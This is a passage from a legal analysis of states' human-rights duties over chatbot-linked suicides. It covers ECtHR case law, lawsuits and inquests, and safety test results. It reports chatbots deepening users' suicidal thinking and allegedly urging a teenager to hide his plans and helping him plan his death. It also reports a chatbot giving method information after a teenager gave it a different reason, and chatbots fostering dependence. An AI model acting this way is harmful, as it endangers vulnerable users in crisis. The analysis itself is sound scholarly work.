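The Court then decided the association's complaint under Article 8 and did not rule on whether Switzerland had breached Article 2. It derived from Article 8 a right to effective protection from the serious effects of climate change on life, health, well-being and quality of life. It found a violation by sixteen votes to one (European Court of Human Rights, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, 2024), because Switzerland had not set a national limit on its emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had been slow to pass the necessary laws.

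The authority of the definition of an imminent risk was uncertain in 2024 because it did not decide the outcome. Lawyers could also object that the Court had tied its flexible reading to the irreversibility of climate change. A chatbot's defects are usually reversible, because the company can change the model or withdraw it.

The judgment is more directly useful on the margin of appreciation. The Court gave states little freedom over whether to commit to fighting climate change and what goals to set, but wide freedom over how to meet them. If it treated a proven danger from chatbots in the same way, a government could choose between licensing, testing and liability rules but could not decide to do nothing. The argument for a narrow margin is weaker for chatbots, however, because it rested largely on the gravity of climate change and the interests of future generations.

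### Cannavacciuolo v. Italy

For decades people illegally dumped, buried and burned waste on private land between Naples and Caserta, in an area known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires. Organised crime groups did much of it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025), some 2.9 million people live there, and investigators have recorded polluted groundwater and higher rates of cancer. On 30 January 2025 a Chamber of the Court found unanimously that Italy had breached Article 2. *Putting Out Fires* (2025), by barristers at FTB Chambers, describes this as the first such finding in a case about environmental pollution. The Ümraniye judgment concerned an explosion, and the Maltese shipyard judgment concerned exposure at work.

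Italy argued that cancer has many causes, and that the applicants needed clear scientific proof that the waste had caused their cancers. The applicants had no such proof. They relied on a 2007 World Health Organization study and on Sentieri, a long-running Italian project that had found unusually high death rates from certain cancers in some of the municipalities. Such studies can show that a population is sicker than its neighbours, but can seldom establish why one resident fell ill. Some of the applicants were not ill.

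The European Court of Human Rights did not require proof of a link between the pollution and each person's illness. In summarising its reasoning, the Court uses the definition from the Swiss case and says there was a sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable risk to life. The risk was imminent because the applicants had lived for a considerable period in municipalities that the authorities had identified as polluted. On this approach, long exposure can make a danger imminent even if nobody can say when it will kill or whom.

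The Campania ruling goes further than the Maltese asbestos case of 2014. Malta's former shipyard workers had breathed asbestos for years, but those without a life-threatening illness had to rely on Article 8, whereas Article 2 covered Campania residents with no diagnosis. The ruling also differs from *L.C.B.*, where both the father's exposure and its link to his daughter's illness were in doubt. Italy could not dispute the exposure because its own ministries had mapped it.

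Corina Heri, writing for Strasbourg Observers, calls this a risk-based approach to causation combined with a duty of due diligence. Scientific uncertainty did not excuse Italy from acting with care once it knew of a serious danger.

The European Court of Human Rights required proof of residence instead of proof of harm, and it applied this requirement strictly. It rejected the complaints of nine applicants because neither they nor their dead relatives had lived in any of the 90 municipalities that government directives listed as affected. Some of these applicants came from towns surrounded by listed municipalities. An Italian Senate committee had said that officials drew up the list on the basis of presumptions, and that pollution might have affected other places too. The Court replied that the national authorities were better placed to decide which places were affected, and that it lacked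 the evidence to go beyond their assessment.

Relying on the official list is convenient for a court, but it makes a government easier to sue if it investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings, and it leaves out some victims if the government draws a narrow boundary. The duty to investigate should limit this problem, since officials who never look may still be treated as knowing what they should have found. But that duty did not help the nine applicants, who challenged the boundary itself.

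No European state had such a list of dangerous chatbots when the Court gave judgment. The closest equivalent would be a regulator's finding that a named product responds dangerously to users in crisis. Heavy users could then point to an officially recognised danger and their own long exposure to it. But toxic smoke harms people whether or not they are already unwell, so a court would probably want evidence that the applicant belonged to the group for whom the chatbot was dangerous.

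The date of official knowledge can also work against applicants. PILA's *ECtHR finds that the Italian State's failure to deal with widespread dumping* (2025) reports that the Court dismissed applicants who had missed the six-month time limit then in force. According to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *In the Land of Fires Italy has violated the right to life*, the judges counted from December 2013, when the emergency became universally and officially known. They used that date because they found that Italy offered no effective remedy to pursue first. An action for damages would not have cleaned up the land, and the environment minister was free to take no action on a complaint. By the same reasoning, a family should not have to wait for a regulator that may ignore complaints about chatbots. Waiting would also be unwise, because if no other remedy existed, the time limit for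 applying to Strasbourg might already be running.

The Court went beyond its usual award of compensation. PILA lists the measures that it required of Italy within two years:

- a comprehensive strategy for the Terra dei Fuochi;
- an independent mechanism to monitor the strategy;
- a public information platform about the situation.

This is a pilot judgment, which the Court uses when one structural failure is likely to produce many similar applications. The European Court of Human Rights' *Overview of the Court's case-law 2025* (2026) highlights the independent body that must check whether the measures against pollution work.

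The judgment did not make it easier for organisations to sue. The Court rejected all five associations that had applied alongside the residents, because only a human being has a life or health to lose. It held that the exception that had helped the Swiss association applies only to climate change. A charity such as the Molly Rose Foundation could therefore support a family's case about a chatbot, but could not normally bring one on behalf of users in general.

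### Should suicide follow domestic violence?

The judges in *Kurt* relied on research to decide what an immediate risk looks like. In *Recognising the Imminence of Suicide Risk*, Garahan (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Essex, argues that judges should do the same for offenders with mental illness. She thinks the wider reading of "immediate" was justified for domestic violence because victims depend on others to protect them and the violence can recur at any time. In her view, mentally ill prisoners with a history of self-harm also depend on others for protection and could harm themselves again at any time, so the risk should count as immediate as soon as the authorities learn of it.

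That moment often comes before prison. Courts frequently have reports on an offender's mental health when they pass sentence, and unlike a prison governor, they can choose a punishment outside prison. Prison staff can do little beyond extra checks or isolation, which they can use only for a short time, while the danger may last for years. Garahan would therefore require sentencing judges to carry out the kind of assessment described in *Kurt*. If prison could not manage the risk of suicide, judges would have to impose a different sentence or breach Article 2.

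She finds some support in *Servet Gündüz and Others v. Turkey* (2011), about a conscript who killed himself. The Court held that, before he began his service, the army should have examined more thoroughly whether his psychological problems and drug addiction were compatible with military life. The duty arose when the army decided to place a vulnerable man in a dangerous setting, and did not depend on a crisis in his last days.

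The Court does consider a prisoner's psychiatric history when it decides whether a risk was immediate, so her claim that it disregards this history is too bleak. A history of mental health problems and earlier suicide attempts are among the five factors in *Fernandes de Oliveira*, but the Court has declined to treat them as sufficient without recent signs of distress.

The main objection is that suicide is harder to predict. Garahan cites research showing that about half of those who die by suicide in prison had previously harmed themselves, and that such a history multiplies the risk by six to eleven. These figures are of limited help to a judge because the risk to any one prisoner may still be low. Suppose that one prisoner in a thousand without such a history dies by suicide in a year. Even an elevenfold increase would bring the risk to only about 1%, whereas Melanie Rabone's risk was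 about 5% on the day she left hospital. In *Younger v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the Court refused to treat every prisoner as a real and immediate suicide risk, and a rule based on history alone would come close to treating a large share of them that way.

Garahan replies that unpredictability was a reason to widen the duty in domestic violence cases, and that a sentencing judge can use an offender's medical history. The second point is sound, but the first is a debatable reading of *Kurt*. The Grand Chamber said that a perpetrator's behaviour may become *more* predictable when violence is clearly escalating. It did not need an exact date because the pattern itself was a warning. Suicidal crises do not always follow such a pattern, and some develop within hours.

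Garahan's better argument is that her proposal is mild. Judges tend to accept a lower threshold when a protective measure imposes little burden, as they did over the student's pistol in *Kotilainen*. A community sentence with treatment does no harm to the many offenders who would have survived prison, and Garahan cites a comparison across eight European countries in which prison cost more than the most closely supervised alternatives. The proposal would be much less persuasive if it required locking people up for their own safety, as the dispute over open psychiatric wards shows. Protecting a suicidal person often means restraining the person whose rights are at stake, rather than someone else, as when a husband is restrained to protect his wife.

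The idea would apply to only some chatbot users. A doctor who knows that a suicidal patient talks to a chatbot every night could reasonably have a duty to ask about it, without any new legal theory. A regulator has no such information about individual users, but it could borrow the method of *Kurt* by reviewing research on how a product affects people in crisis before deciding that it knows of no danger.

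### How far the wider reading extends

In suicide cases, the Court has so far considered only a short period before the death, as in *Hasani* (2025). The reasoning in *Kurt* and *Cannavacciuolo* did not help A.H.'s brother. For dangers that threaten the public, the Court has looked much further ahead. The European Court of Human Rights guide cites *Erdal Muhammet Arslan and Others v. Türkiye* (2023), in which the Court held that states must reduce the effects of foreseeable natural disasters such as earthquakes, even though nobody can say when the next one will strike. The 2026 judgment on the boy at Irpin also concerned a long-standing danger.

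A family's chances in court after a death involving a chatbot therefore depend heavily on whether the court sees the user or the product as the source of the danger. The table compares what the Court required in five cases. For KlimaSeniorinnen, it lists the Court's conditions for relying on Article 2, which the Court did not apply in that case.

| Judgment | Knowledge | Closeness of the risk | Identification of victims |
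|---|---|---|---|
| *Osman* (1998) | What the police knew, or would have known had they done their job | Real and immediate at some decisive stage | One or more identified people |
| *Kurt* (2021) | What a proper risk assessment would have revealed, in the light of research on domestic violence | Real and immediate, but the time and place of an attack may be unpredictable | Every family member who may be at risk, each considered separately |
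| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) | Scientific evidence that the government cannot seriously dispute | A serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat, close in substance and in time | A specific person whom the danger affects; an association may represent such people in climate cases only |
| *Cannavacciuolo* (2025) | A serious danger that the state has officially recognised, even if its effect on each person is unproven | Long exposure is enough | Residents of the officially listed municipalities |
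| *Hasani* (2025) | What officials knew about the person's state of mind | Signs of an immediate risk in the days before death | One person already known to the authorities |

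## Deaths, lawsuits and inquests that put states on notice, 2023 to 2026

A family has to show that the authorities had some reason to look at chatbots before their relative's death, whether the court treats the user or the product as the source of danger. Reports of earlier deaths can provide that reason. These reports begin in Belgium in March 2023. Most of the later cases are lawsuits in the United States, which European officials would usually have learned about from the news.

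### A death in Belgium

A Belgian father of two in his thirties, who had become very anxious about climate change, took his own life after confiding for six weeks in Eliza, a chatbot from an American start-up. His widow found the conversations, and journalists at the newspaper La Libre read them. According to *'We will live as one in heaven'*, a summary by the national news agency Belga, the chatbot's replies almost always followed his reasoning and seemed to deepen his worries. When he shared suicidal thoughts, the chatbot did not try to dissuade him.

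Journalists saw the chats, so their content is well documented. The claim that the chats caused his death rests on the opinions of his widow and his psychiatrist, who both believed he would otherwise have lived. His widow had been worried about his mental state before he started using Eliza. Other Belgian journalists had known of the case for weeks but could not assess the link objectively. No Belgian court or prosecutor appears to have published a finding.

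Later summaries were less careful. The OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the death as a direct result of the chatbot's replies. It also describes the chatbot as based on ChatGPT, but the chatbot ran on GPT-J, an openly available model. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated and warns that the database does not represent its official views.

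The date the government learned of the death is unusually clear. La Libre published the story on 28 March 2023, and the Brussels Times reports that the family had spoken to Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation, the week before. Michel said it was essential to identify who was responsible. He set up a working group to study the European Union's draft AI Act and propose changes, La Libre reported in *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023).

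The start-up also changed its product to direct people who expressed suicidal thoughts to prevention services. An applicant must show that a reasonable measure was available, and this change was cheap and quick to make. But in March 2023 Belgium had evidence about only one man and one small app, which was not enough to show whether the much larger general assistants had the same fault.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

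In autumn 2024 Megan Garcia, from Florida, sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company runs Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters. Garcia argues that her son became increasingly isolated from real life while having highly sexualised conversations with a chatbot, as Fortune (2025) reported. *Four Landmark Cases on AI Chatbot Harm to Children and the Vulnerable*, by the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street Chambers, says that in the last exchange the boy told a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character that he would "come home" to her, and the chatbot encouraged him to do so. Out of context, those words do not refer to suicide, so a filter that searched for dangerous terms would probably have missed them.

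Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. At this stage an American judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy, so the ruling did not decide why the boy died.

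Companies often settle such claims before trial, usually without admitting fault. A settlement can compensate a family, but no judge then decides what happened, and the company's internal documents may never become public. A government learns little from the settlement except that the company preferred to pay.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died on 11 April 2025. On 26 August, his parents sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in the first lawsuit of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family, and helped him plan his death.

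OpenAI's moderation software estimates the probability that each message and image contains self-harm content. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers also allege that it flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory, a store of details about each user, allegedly contained his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". The lawyers say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although they automatically block requests for copyrighted texts.

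These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and a score assigned by software does not mean that any employee knew about the boy. The lawyers' claim that an analysis of whole conversations would have revealed an escalating crisis is also hypothetical. By their own account, the last image he sent, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. A rule requiring companies to act on high scores might have triggered a response weeks earlier, but that image would not have triggered one.

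OpenAI argued in court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats showed it had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). He had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts had recurred for several years before he first used it. This is a serious defence on causation, but it supports the parents on another point. If the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times, it must have been responding repeatedly to signs of danger.

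OpenAI had also conceded that its "systems did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". Cristina Frattone and Federico Ruggeri's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) quotes this admission and points out that the case may depend on whether California law counts a chatbot as a product. A court could dismiss the claim because a chatbot is a service, or because its replies are speech, without deciding whether it is dangerous, so a defeat for the family would not necessarily reassure a European regulator that the chatbot is safe.

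The British government knew of the Raines' lawsuit by September 2025. On 1 September a member of the House of Lords asked how the lawsuit would affect public policy and the protection of vulnerable people. Leong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied on 23 September that the government was deeply concerned about every suicide, and that services covered by the Online Safety Act had to protect children from suicide content, including content generated by AI. He did not assess the parents' allegations. Between the question and his reply, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, ordered several companies to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots.

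### Carrier and the coordinated cases

By November 2025, OpenAI faced seven lawsuits in California linking ChatGPT to suicides and severe mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) concerns a request to handle many of these cases together, including Raine's. By July 2026 there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The litigation could last for years. In August the judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

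A Canadian case followed on 11 June 2026. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025. CP24's *Canadian mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) reports the claim by her mother, Kristie Carrier, that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times. ChatGPT allegedly directed her to crisis services at first, but after OpenAI made its replies sound more human, it criticised her partner and agreed with her that hotlines were unhelpful. Narcity's *New Brunswick woman sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led to daughter's death* notes that no court has tested these allegations.

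The Raines allege that OpenAI's software detected their son's crisis and that the company did nothing about it, whereas Kristie Carrier alleges that OpenAI's safety systems never flagged her daughter's conversations for human review. If she is right, even a law requiring companies to report their most serious cases to the authorities might not have brought her daughter to anyone's attention.

Canada is not a party to the Convention, but its government faced a situation that a European government could also face. A resident had died after using an American product, and her family had sued in California. The Canadian government had introduced an online safety bill the day before the lawsuit. BetaKit's *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* (2026) reports that the bill would make chatbot providers liable for harms. Global News' *Canadian mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT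 encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) adds that the bill would require social media companies, but not chatbot providers, to exclude children under 16.

404 Media quotes a conversation in which Austin Gordon, whose suicide led to another lawsuit against OpenAI, said that he wanted to get back together with his former partner. The chatbot replied that he could keep talking to it whatever he did, then agreed with him that trying to win her back was a bad idea for the moment. A company's lawyer could present this reply as sensible advice, while a family's lawyer could cite it as evidence that the product fostered dependence.

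OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to halt a separate federal wrongful-death lawsuit until the Californian courts had dealt with the coordinated cases. He refused, the Daily Journal reported, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, and these may differ between harm to others and self-harm. The same distinction matters under Article 2. If a government received a report that a chatbot had helped somebody plan an attack, it would learn little about how the chatbot responds to a person thinking of suicide.

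### When American states sued

American officials warned chatbot companies about harm to children before any state sued OpenAI. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued OpenAI, 44 state attorneys general told 11 companies that they would "answer for it" if their products harmed children, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025).

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports the state's central claim that the company knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, pointed to Joshua Enneking's death in 2025. The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI "never alerted authorities" to Enneking's imminent and specific plans. OpenAI had said in August 2025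 that it was not referring conversations about self-harm to the police.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The alleged harms include promoting, assisting with or failing to discourage suicide, and encouraging delusions. The states also say that users can easily get around some of the safeguards, and that OpenAI released one model after another without enough safety testing.

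A lawsuit by an attorney general carries more weight than a private one, because a public official has decided that the evidence justifies using the state's powers. But it is still an allegation, and these eight lawsuits are not independent, because the states coordinated them, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. A deception claim also does not require proof that the chatbot caused anyone's death, so an attorney general could win by showing that the advertising was misleading.

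On the same day, Charbel Habib sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. It adds that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The lack of another explanation does not prove that the chatbot was responsible, but the case is unusual because in several others the families' opponents have been able to point to earlier illness.

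### The inquest into the death of Luca Cella Walker

The most important European case reached a public hearing in Winchester, England, on 31 March 2026. Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, had died on 4 May 2025. Detective Sergeant Garry Knight, who investigated the death, told the inquest that the boy had asked ChatGPT at about 12.30 that night for advice on ending his life. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for ‘most successful’ way* (2026) reports that the chatbot suggested he contact a support organisation, but provided the information after he gave another reason for asking. Knight called the exchange "quite chilling and upsetting reading".

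The boy's parents had known nothing of his difficulties and described them as an "invisible battle". The inquest also heard that a culture of bullying at his former school had been a formative factor. *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, from the online news digest Particle.news, reports that police recovered his phone and found 14 farewell messages, and that the inquest recorded his death as suicide. It also reports that OpenAI said it was updating ChatGPT to detect distress better.

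The evidence here is stronger than in the lawsuits, because a police officer with no financial interest in the result had read the conversation and described it in a public hearing. It shows how ChatGPT answered a 16-year-old in the hours before he died, but not that he would have lived if the chatbot had refused. The press reports mention no finding that the chatbot contributed to his death, whereas the coroner in the Molly Russell inquest named online content in his conclusion.

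The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said that ChatGPT seemed to show some concern about why the boy was asking, but that this "certainly doesn't stop the conversation". He was worried about the impact of AI software but said he felt unable to act because its scope was growing so fast. No prevention report about this death, or any other death involving a chatbot, appears to be public.

Wilkinson's reason for not acting is hard to accept, because the recipient of a prevention report, not the coroner, decides on the remedy. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Chapter 16*, the Chief Coroner's guidance on these reports, suggests that a national problem may call for a report to a national or regulatory body. He could have written to OpenAI, to Ofcom or to the government department responsible for online safety. The best argument for his restraint is that the guidance also requires a coroner to consider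 all the available evidence relevant to the concern before reporting, and the press reports mention no evidence from OpenAI about how its safeguards worked that night.

A prevention report would have proved when its recipient knew of the danger. Without one, a family in a later case would have to rely on what a detective and a coroner knew and on what the newspapers had reported. Police and coroners are public authorities, but neither regulates chatbots. In the Ümraniye case, the Court dated the authorities' knowledge from the day the experts' report reached the councils that ran the tip. A government might therefore argue that what a police officer finds on one boy's phone does not count as notice to the ministry. That argument would be much weaker after 31 March 2026, because the evidence was public by then and the ministry employs people to follow this subject.

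### Other inquests in Europe

Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death* reports on the inquest into the death of a 23-year-old woman. Police found that the last recorded activity on her phone was a series of messages asking ChatGPT for help on 30 July 2024. She had no other contacts. Her body lay undiscovered for about a year, the pathologist could not determine the cause of death, and detectives found no clear sign that she had intended to die. The coroner recorded an open conclusion. The case is evidence that an isolated person in distress turned to a chatbot, but not that she took her own life or that the replies harmed her.

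No European prosecutor appears to have charged a chatbot company or its managers over a suicide, which leaves the Walker inquest as the fullest public investigation in Europe.

### What the duty to investigate would require

When there is reason to think that another person or an organisation contributed to a death, the Article 2 duty to investigate requires the authorities to take reasonable steps to secure the evidence and establish the facts. It does not require the police to treat every suicide as a possible crime. But now that these cases are public, investigators would find it hard to justify ignoring a chatbot on a young person's phone when nothing else explains the death.

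So far the evidence has nearly always come from the dead person's own devices. The Belgian widow found her husband's chats, and the Raines learned of their son's chats only by searching his devices after he died. Their lawyers write that OpenAI's role would otherwise have remained hidden. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, aged 29, whose family knew nothing of what she had told the chatbot. If the phone is locked, or the user has deleted the conversation, investigators must ask the company for the chats.

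The police or the coroner should ask the company to preserve the person's conversations as soon as they know that the person used a chatbot, because the company may routinely delete old conversations, partly to comply with privacy law. Getting the records is harder when the company is abroad and nobody suspects a crime, because most arrangements for sharing evidence between countries are designed for criminal cases. In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand information for an inquest into a child's death, but only from the services that the Act covers.

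The Court's ruling on Telegram does not prevent a request for one dead user's conversations, made under a court's supervision and with the family's knowledge. The ruling condemned a law that gave the security services access to everyone's messages. A request for one person's conversations is much more limited, though it may still affect other people the user wrote about.

The conversation alone may not be enough to establish the chatbot's role. *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests*, the law firm Hill Dickinson's advice to hospitals and other care providers that use AI, recommends preserving usage logs, version histories and risk assessments. Chatbot companies would need to preserve the same records. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour several times while Alice Carrier was using it, so investigators would have to know which version produced each reply and what instructions it was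 running under. They would also have to know whether the safety software flagged anything and whether an employee saw the flag. Only the company can provide most of this information.

English law does not always require such a wide inquiry. An inquest normally establishes who died and when, where and how, and its conclusion must not appear to decide anyone's civil liability. A coroner has to examine the broader circumstances if the state may have breached Article 2. This is a difficulty for the first families, who may need that broader investigation to find out whether the state had any reason to act.

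### From the company's knowledge to the state's

An unproved allegation can still matter. The operational duty in *Kurt* began with a complaint of violence, which obliged the police to assess the danger before they knew whether the complaint was true. By the same logic, a detailed complaint that quotes a chatbot's replies should prompt a responsible government to ask questions, though it should not by itself justify banning the product.

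Courts also have to guard against hindsight, and families' lawyers naturally choose the most alarming passages from thousands of messages. The problem is smaller when courts assess what the chatbot wrote than when they assess what the user wrote. It is uncertain even afterwards whether a teenager's remark in January was a sign of real danger, but a court can judge whether the software should have given a suicidal boy the information he asked for without knowing that he later died.

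Individual cases cannot show how common such replies are. Families sue when they find damaging conversations, while people whom a chatbot helped through a crisis have no reason to go to court. A dozen well-documented deaths among hundreds of millions of users could result from a rare fault or a widespread one.

According to the complaint in the Raine case, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages, which no public authority knew about. But the British government knew of the lawsuit by September 2025, and anyone who read the complaint could learn that OpenAI's software scored messages for signs of self-harm. From then on, officials had an obvious reason to ask the company how many other users' messages it had flagged.

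## What company data and tests of chatbots show, 2025 and 2026

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimate of how many people show signs of planning suicide while using ChatGPT. Since then, researchers have tested publicly available chatbots in thousands of scripted conversations, and regulators have surveyed young users. Governments can learn a good deal from this material about how often people in crisis turn to chatbots and what replies they get, but very little about whether chatbots cause or prevent deaths.

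### OpenAI's estimate

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the number of weekly users at roughly 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

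OpenAI writes detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like, asks outside mental health experts to review them, and uses an automated system to flag conversations. It warned that any such system must trade off precision (the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous) against recall (the share of dangerous conversations that are flagged).

False alarms are a serious problem when the danger is rare. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are in danger, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and almost 10,000 by mistake. For the same reason, a government that made companies report every flagged user to the police could send officers mostly to people in no danger. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimate of 1.2 million is too high or too low.

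The estimate covers a single week, and multiplying it by 52 for a yearly total would count many people more than once. It also leaves out users who gave only indirect signs, who may be an important group. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites research on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

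Peart and colleagues still cited the 0.15% figure in November 2026. A government could use it to estimate the number of such people in its own country, but only by assuming that the country's users resemble the world average. For a country with 10 million weekly users, the estimate would be about 15,000 such people a week.

### Scores from the companies' own tests

OpenAI also reported an automated test of its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The new version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 91% of the conversations, compared with 77% for the version released on 15 August 2025. The company said clinicians who rated 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

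OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so ordinary failure rates should be much lower than 9% or 23%. For real conversations it reported only a 65% fall in replies that broke its guidelines. Without the earlier failure rate, readers can't work out how many people still received poor replies. If the old version had failed 5% of the 1.2 million people in one week, a 65% fall would still have left 21,000 people with a poor reply, compared with about 400 if it had failed 0.1%.

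In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. According to a later post, it has since introduced safety summaries, which carry relevant context from one conversation into another.

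Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Each company wrote its own test, so comparing different companies' scores does not show which product is safer.

### Tests with a single question

In 2025 Ryan McBain of the American research institute RAND and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and collected 9,000 replies. Experts had sorted the questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be. A review of such studies, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), reports that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least dangerous questions, and that all three chatbots declined to answer the most dangerous ones. The chatbots were unreliable on the questions in between,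 which might come from a student, a worried parent or somebody in despair.

The review found the same pattern in three other studies that compared chatbots with clinical standards. In one, ChatGPT and Gemini rated the most acute cases among American veterans as less serious than clinicians did, and the least acute as more serious. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, whatever their level of risk. This matters for a state that wants chatbots to alert the authorities, because unnecessary hospital admission interferes with liberty.

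The quality of chatbots' replies also depends on how explicitly users express suicidal thoughts. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another test, chatbots replied inappropriately to at least 20% of short descriptions of people with mental health symptoms, compared with 7% for human therapists.

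The models in McBain's study are now several generations old, so his results are better evidence about the chatbots available in 2025 than about those available today.

### Distress that emerges gradually

Peart, Hafner and Rocher, all at the University of Oxford, tested whether a chatbot detects signs of trouble that a user mentions in passing. With three community mental health workers from London, they wrote a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. A depressed user might mention sleeping badly, eating little and avoiding people. In some conversations all five signs came in the last message, and in others they came one at a time.

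The support workers decided what a good reply would be in each of nine scenarios, from gently suggesting support to dealing with the user's safety before the task. They expected almost the same reply however the user had spread the signs. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026 and graded the last reply. The table gives the share of replies that met the support workers' standard.

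| Model | All five signs in one message | Signs spread across the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The standard was demanding. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested some form of support in 71% of conversations, but the support workers usually wanted a firmer reply. Grok 4.3 did not acknowledge the user's distress in 57% of conversations.

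These results do not contradict OpenAI's claim of 95% reliability in long conversations. OpenAI tested replies to people who asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, whereas none of Peart's simulated users mentioned a plan to die. Her study is therefore evidence about how well chatbots recognise distress, not about how they reply to somebody in an acute crisis.

The researchers also accessed the models through a programming interface, without the hidden instructions, memory and safety filters that a company may add to its app, so ordinary users of ChatGPT or Grok might have received better replies.

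Peart and colleagues suggest that the gap between models may come from how each developer tells its model to weigh a user's wellbeing against the task the user has set, though their data cannot prove it. One company's model met the standard in most of the spread-out conversations, while four others almost never did, so such replies were technically possible by the summer of 2026.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests chatbots with simulated teenagers who disclose more or less, accept or refuse help, and sometimes push back against a chatbot's limits. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety checks. Adding an instruction adapted to teenage users cut the failure rate to 24.9%, a large improvement from a simple measure. But the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

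### What happens when the user refuses help

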